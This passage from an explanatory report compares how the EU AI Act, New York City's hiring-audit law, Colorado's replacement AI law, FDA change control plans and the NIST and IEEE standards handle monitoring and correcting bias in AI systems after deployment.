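None of these remedies reduces the bias, and customers usually cannot retrain a commercial model. A fund could remove founders' names and universities before giving an application to the model, though other details might still reveal them. Instructing the model to be fair is less dependable. Facchini cites research in which telling a model to ignore content related to discrimination widened a racial gap.

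All of this evidence on drift comes from one simulated task. Nobody received any money, so the study cannot show whether the favoured founders would have built better companies, and Facchini does not claim that preferring elite universities is unfair. The pitches were only 62 to 65 words long and contained no sales figures or accounts, so a model may give the university more weight than it would in a full application. A fund could test this by swapping the names and universities in its own past applications and running them through the model it uses.

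## What do laws and standards require after deployment?

Few rules require an organisation to compare groups after launch, and those that do rarely require it to correct what it finds. The table compares the main rules on four points.

| Rule | Who must monitor | Results split by group? | Are affected people heard? | What a finding requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider and the deployer | Not in the monitoring rules | They are informed and can complain | Correction if the system breaks the Act, suspension if it may pose a risk |
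| New York City hiring law | An independent auditor, yearly | Yes, by sex, race and both combined | They are informed | Publication |
| Colorado law, from January 2027 | Nobody has to test for bias | No | They can ask for a review of their own case | A new look at that decision |
| FDA change plans | The manufacturer, as its plan describes | Recommended | Not required | No release under the plan if an update fails its tests |
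| NIST and IEEE standards | Organisations that choose to follow them | Bias evaluation, without a fixed method | Yes | Left to the organisation |

### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that sells a hiring tool is a provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. The main duties, which cover "high-risk" systems, have not started yet. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

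Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's technical requirements. These include examining training data for bias, so a provider would struggle to justify ignoring groups altogether. But Article 72 does not mention groups, and a provider that tracked only average accuracy might argue that it had complied. Article 13 does mention them, requiring the instructions for use to give the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate".

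The European Commission was originally supposed to set a binding template for monitoring plans. It now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties start. A template with a row for each group's error rate would help, though providers wouldn't have to use it.

Providers must also take corrective action under Article 20 when a system no longer complies with the Act, a duty listed in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. They can repair the system, disable it or take it off the market. Article 20 does not specify a fairness gap that triggers this duty.

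The European Commission's *Article 26* page describes one stricter duty for deployers. A deployer that has reason to think a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities, without first having to prove harm. But an employer that never compares the system's results across groups may never have such a reason. Deployers must also report serious incidents immediately. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, counts a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, which presumably covers unlawful discrimination.

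Two rules weaken the deployer's monitoring further. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by following existing internal governance rules, which need not involve a fairness check. Other deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, with a minimum of six months. An employer that evaluates new recruits after a year would need to keep the logs for more than six months to find out whether the tool had scored some groups too low.

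Affected people receive information but have no role in monitoring. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. People can also complain to the authorities. National equality bodies can obtain a provider's or deployer's documents through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, but those documents could reveal only gaps the company had looked for.

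### Sensitive data for bias checks

EU law mostly prohibits organisations from processing data on race, religion, health or sexual orientation. Article 4a of the AI Act, added by the July 2026 amendments and already in force, makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. The amendments extended the permission, without adding a duty to check for bias, to deployers and to other AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the reason that these can also be sources of bias, and one of its examples is a tool that scores applications for public permits.

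An organisation may use the exception only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict access to the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

These safeguards protect people's privacy but make continuous monitoring harder. After deleting the data, an organisation may have to ask people for it again to find out whether the gap has returned. The organisation is also not allowed to pass the data to anyone else, so an employer that knows its applicants' ethnicity cannot send those records to the vendor, which has the main duty to monitor. The employer could instead calculate the results for each group and send only the totals, as long as no group is so small that the totals identify someone. The totals could also serve as a baseline after the individual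 records have been deleted.

### Feedback loops and new assessments

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use must eliminate the risk of self-reinforcing loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this kind of learning as automatic, so the duty covers a credit model that updates itself every night on new repayments. It probably doesn't cover a model that staff retrain once a year on the loans it approved, although neither model learns anything about the people it refused.

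Before launch, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring, credit and welfare systems, the provider does this itself, without an outside body. *Article 43*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

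Providers therefore need a new assessment only if the system itself changes. If a hiring tool starts to fail a group because different people are applying, its provider has to monitor and correct it but does not have to assess it again. Retraining that the provider described in the first assessment doesn't require a new one either. This gives providers a good reason to plan updates early, but not necessarily to include a check on each group in those plans.

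Older systems may never have to meet the Act's high-risk duties. A system already on the market when those duties start is covered only if its design later changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling new copies of an unchanged design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but those for private employers and lenders have no such deadline.

This exemption could discourage corrections. One of the Act's recitals treats a significant design change as essentially the same as a substantial modification. Retraining an old hiring tool to narrow a fairness gap might therefore bring the tool under the Act, while leaving the gap alone would not. Discrimination law applies in both cases, but someone would first have to discover the gap.

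### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires a comparison between groups, which the EU's monitoring rules do not. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

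The law does not require the employer to change or abandon the tool, however low a group's selection rate is. Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and may pool data from several employers. Pooled figures can easily mask disparities in particular jobs, as the pymetrics records showed.

Few employers appear to publish audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. A missing report does not prove a violation, because the law covers only tools that weigh heavily in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the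 same companies.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and carry out yearly impact assessments. Developers would also have had to disclose discrimination risks within 90 days of discovering them, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The state postponed the law to 30 June 2026, then replaced it that May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that it also drops the yearly assessments.

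The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing and health care. It excludes advertising, so it would not apply to a system like the one in the Meta settlement. It does not require developers or deployers to test for bias. After an unfavourable decision, the deployer has 30 days to explain what part the tool played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

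The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and may not simply defer to the tool. As with individual complaints, the company can find a pattern in these reviews only by comparing them. If reviewers overturned 12% of refusals in one group and 4% in another, the company would have reason to investigate the model, but these provisions do not require it to calculate either figure.

The law is more useful for tracking changes to a model. Developers must notify deployers of updates that are likely to materially affect a tool's results, including changes to model parameters and default settings. Both must keep compliance records, which may include version numbers and change logs, for three years. These duties partly address Facchini's complaint that providers change models without telling customers. But developers only have to give notice "within a reasonable time", so it may arrive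 after the change. The notice duty also covers only tools offered for these decisions. A general chatbot usually falls outside the law if its provider neither markets it for these decisions nor permits that use.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). On 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still expected it to start on time (*A view from DC*, 2026). Only the state attorney general enforces these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The US Chamber of Commerce objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing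 the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026).

Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the law also voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a party's own discriminatory use of such a tool. Vendors and employers therefore have some financial reason to look for bias, even without a duty to test.

### Medical devices and updates approved in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a medical device. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. It can then make the updates in the plan without a new application. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and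 risks.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives a hypothetical example of intensive care software that analyses heart, blood pressure and oxygen signals and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan for changing the software would let the manufacturer reduce false alarms as long as the software did not miss more unstable patients. It would also allow changes to make performance consistent across subpopulations, especially where monitoring had shown that the software did worse. The later guidance, which is not binding, also recommends considering groups such as those defined by race, sex and age.

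A plan makes corrections faster because the manufacturer does not have to wait for a new review each time. However, it permits updates but does not require the manufacturer to make one when a gap opens. If a retrained version fails the plan's tests, the manufacturer should not release it, and patients continue with the old version, which still has the gap.

### Voluntary standards

The two best-known standards give affected people a larger role than any of these laws. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) asks organisations to let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes, and to use those reports when evaluating the system. It also asks for a monitoring plan that covers change management and, if necessary, shutting the system down. It warns that AI systems may need more frequent maintenance than other software because of drift.

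Under IEEE 7003-2024, an international engineering association's standard on algorithmic bias, developers should identify the people a system affects and keep a "bias profile", a running record of how they have handled bias. They should also watch for changes in the data and in the link between inputs and outcomes, and update the profile as the system changes.

Both are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them binding. Colorado's 2024 law would have given companies that followed NIST's framework some help in defending themselves, but the repeal removed that incentive.

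### What no rule fixes

None of these rules specify how large a fairness gap must be before an organisation has to retrain its model, how many cases a group needs before a gap counts, or how quickly a correction must follow. The Meta settlement did set numerical targets, but only for Meta's housing ads. In lending, Upstart and its monitor disagreed over how much accuracy a model could lose to become fairer, a question that disparate-impact rules left open.

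A single legal limit on gaps between groups would probably work badly. A five-point gap matters more when a hospital misses complications than when a shop recommends shoes, and retraining is often the wrong remedy. Regulators could instead require each organisation to choose its measure, groups, threshold and deadline before launch, rather than after seeing the results. Organisations could record these choices in EU monitoring plans and FDA change plans, which regulators can already read.
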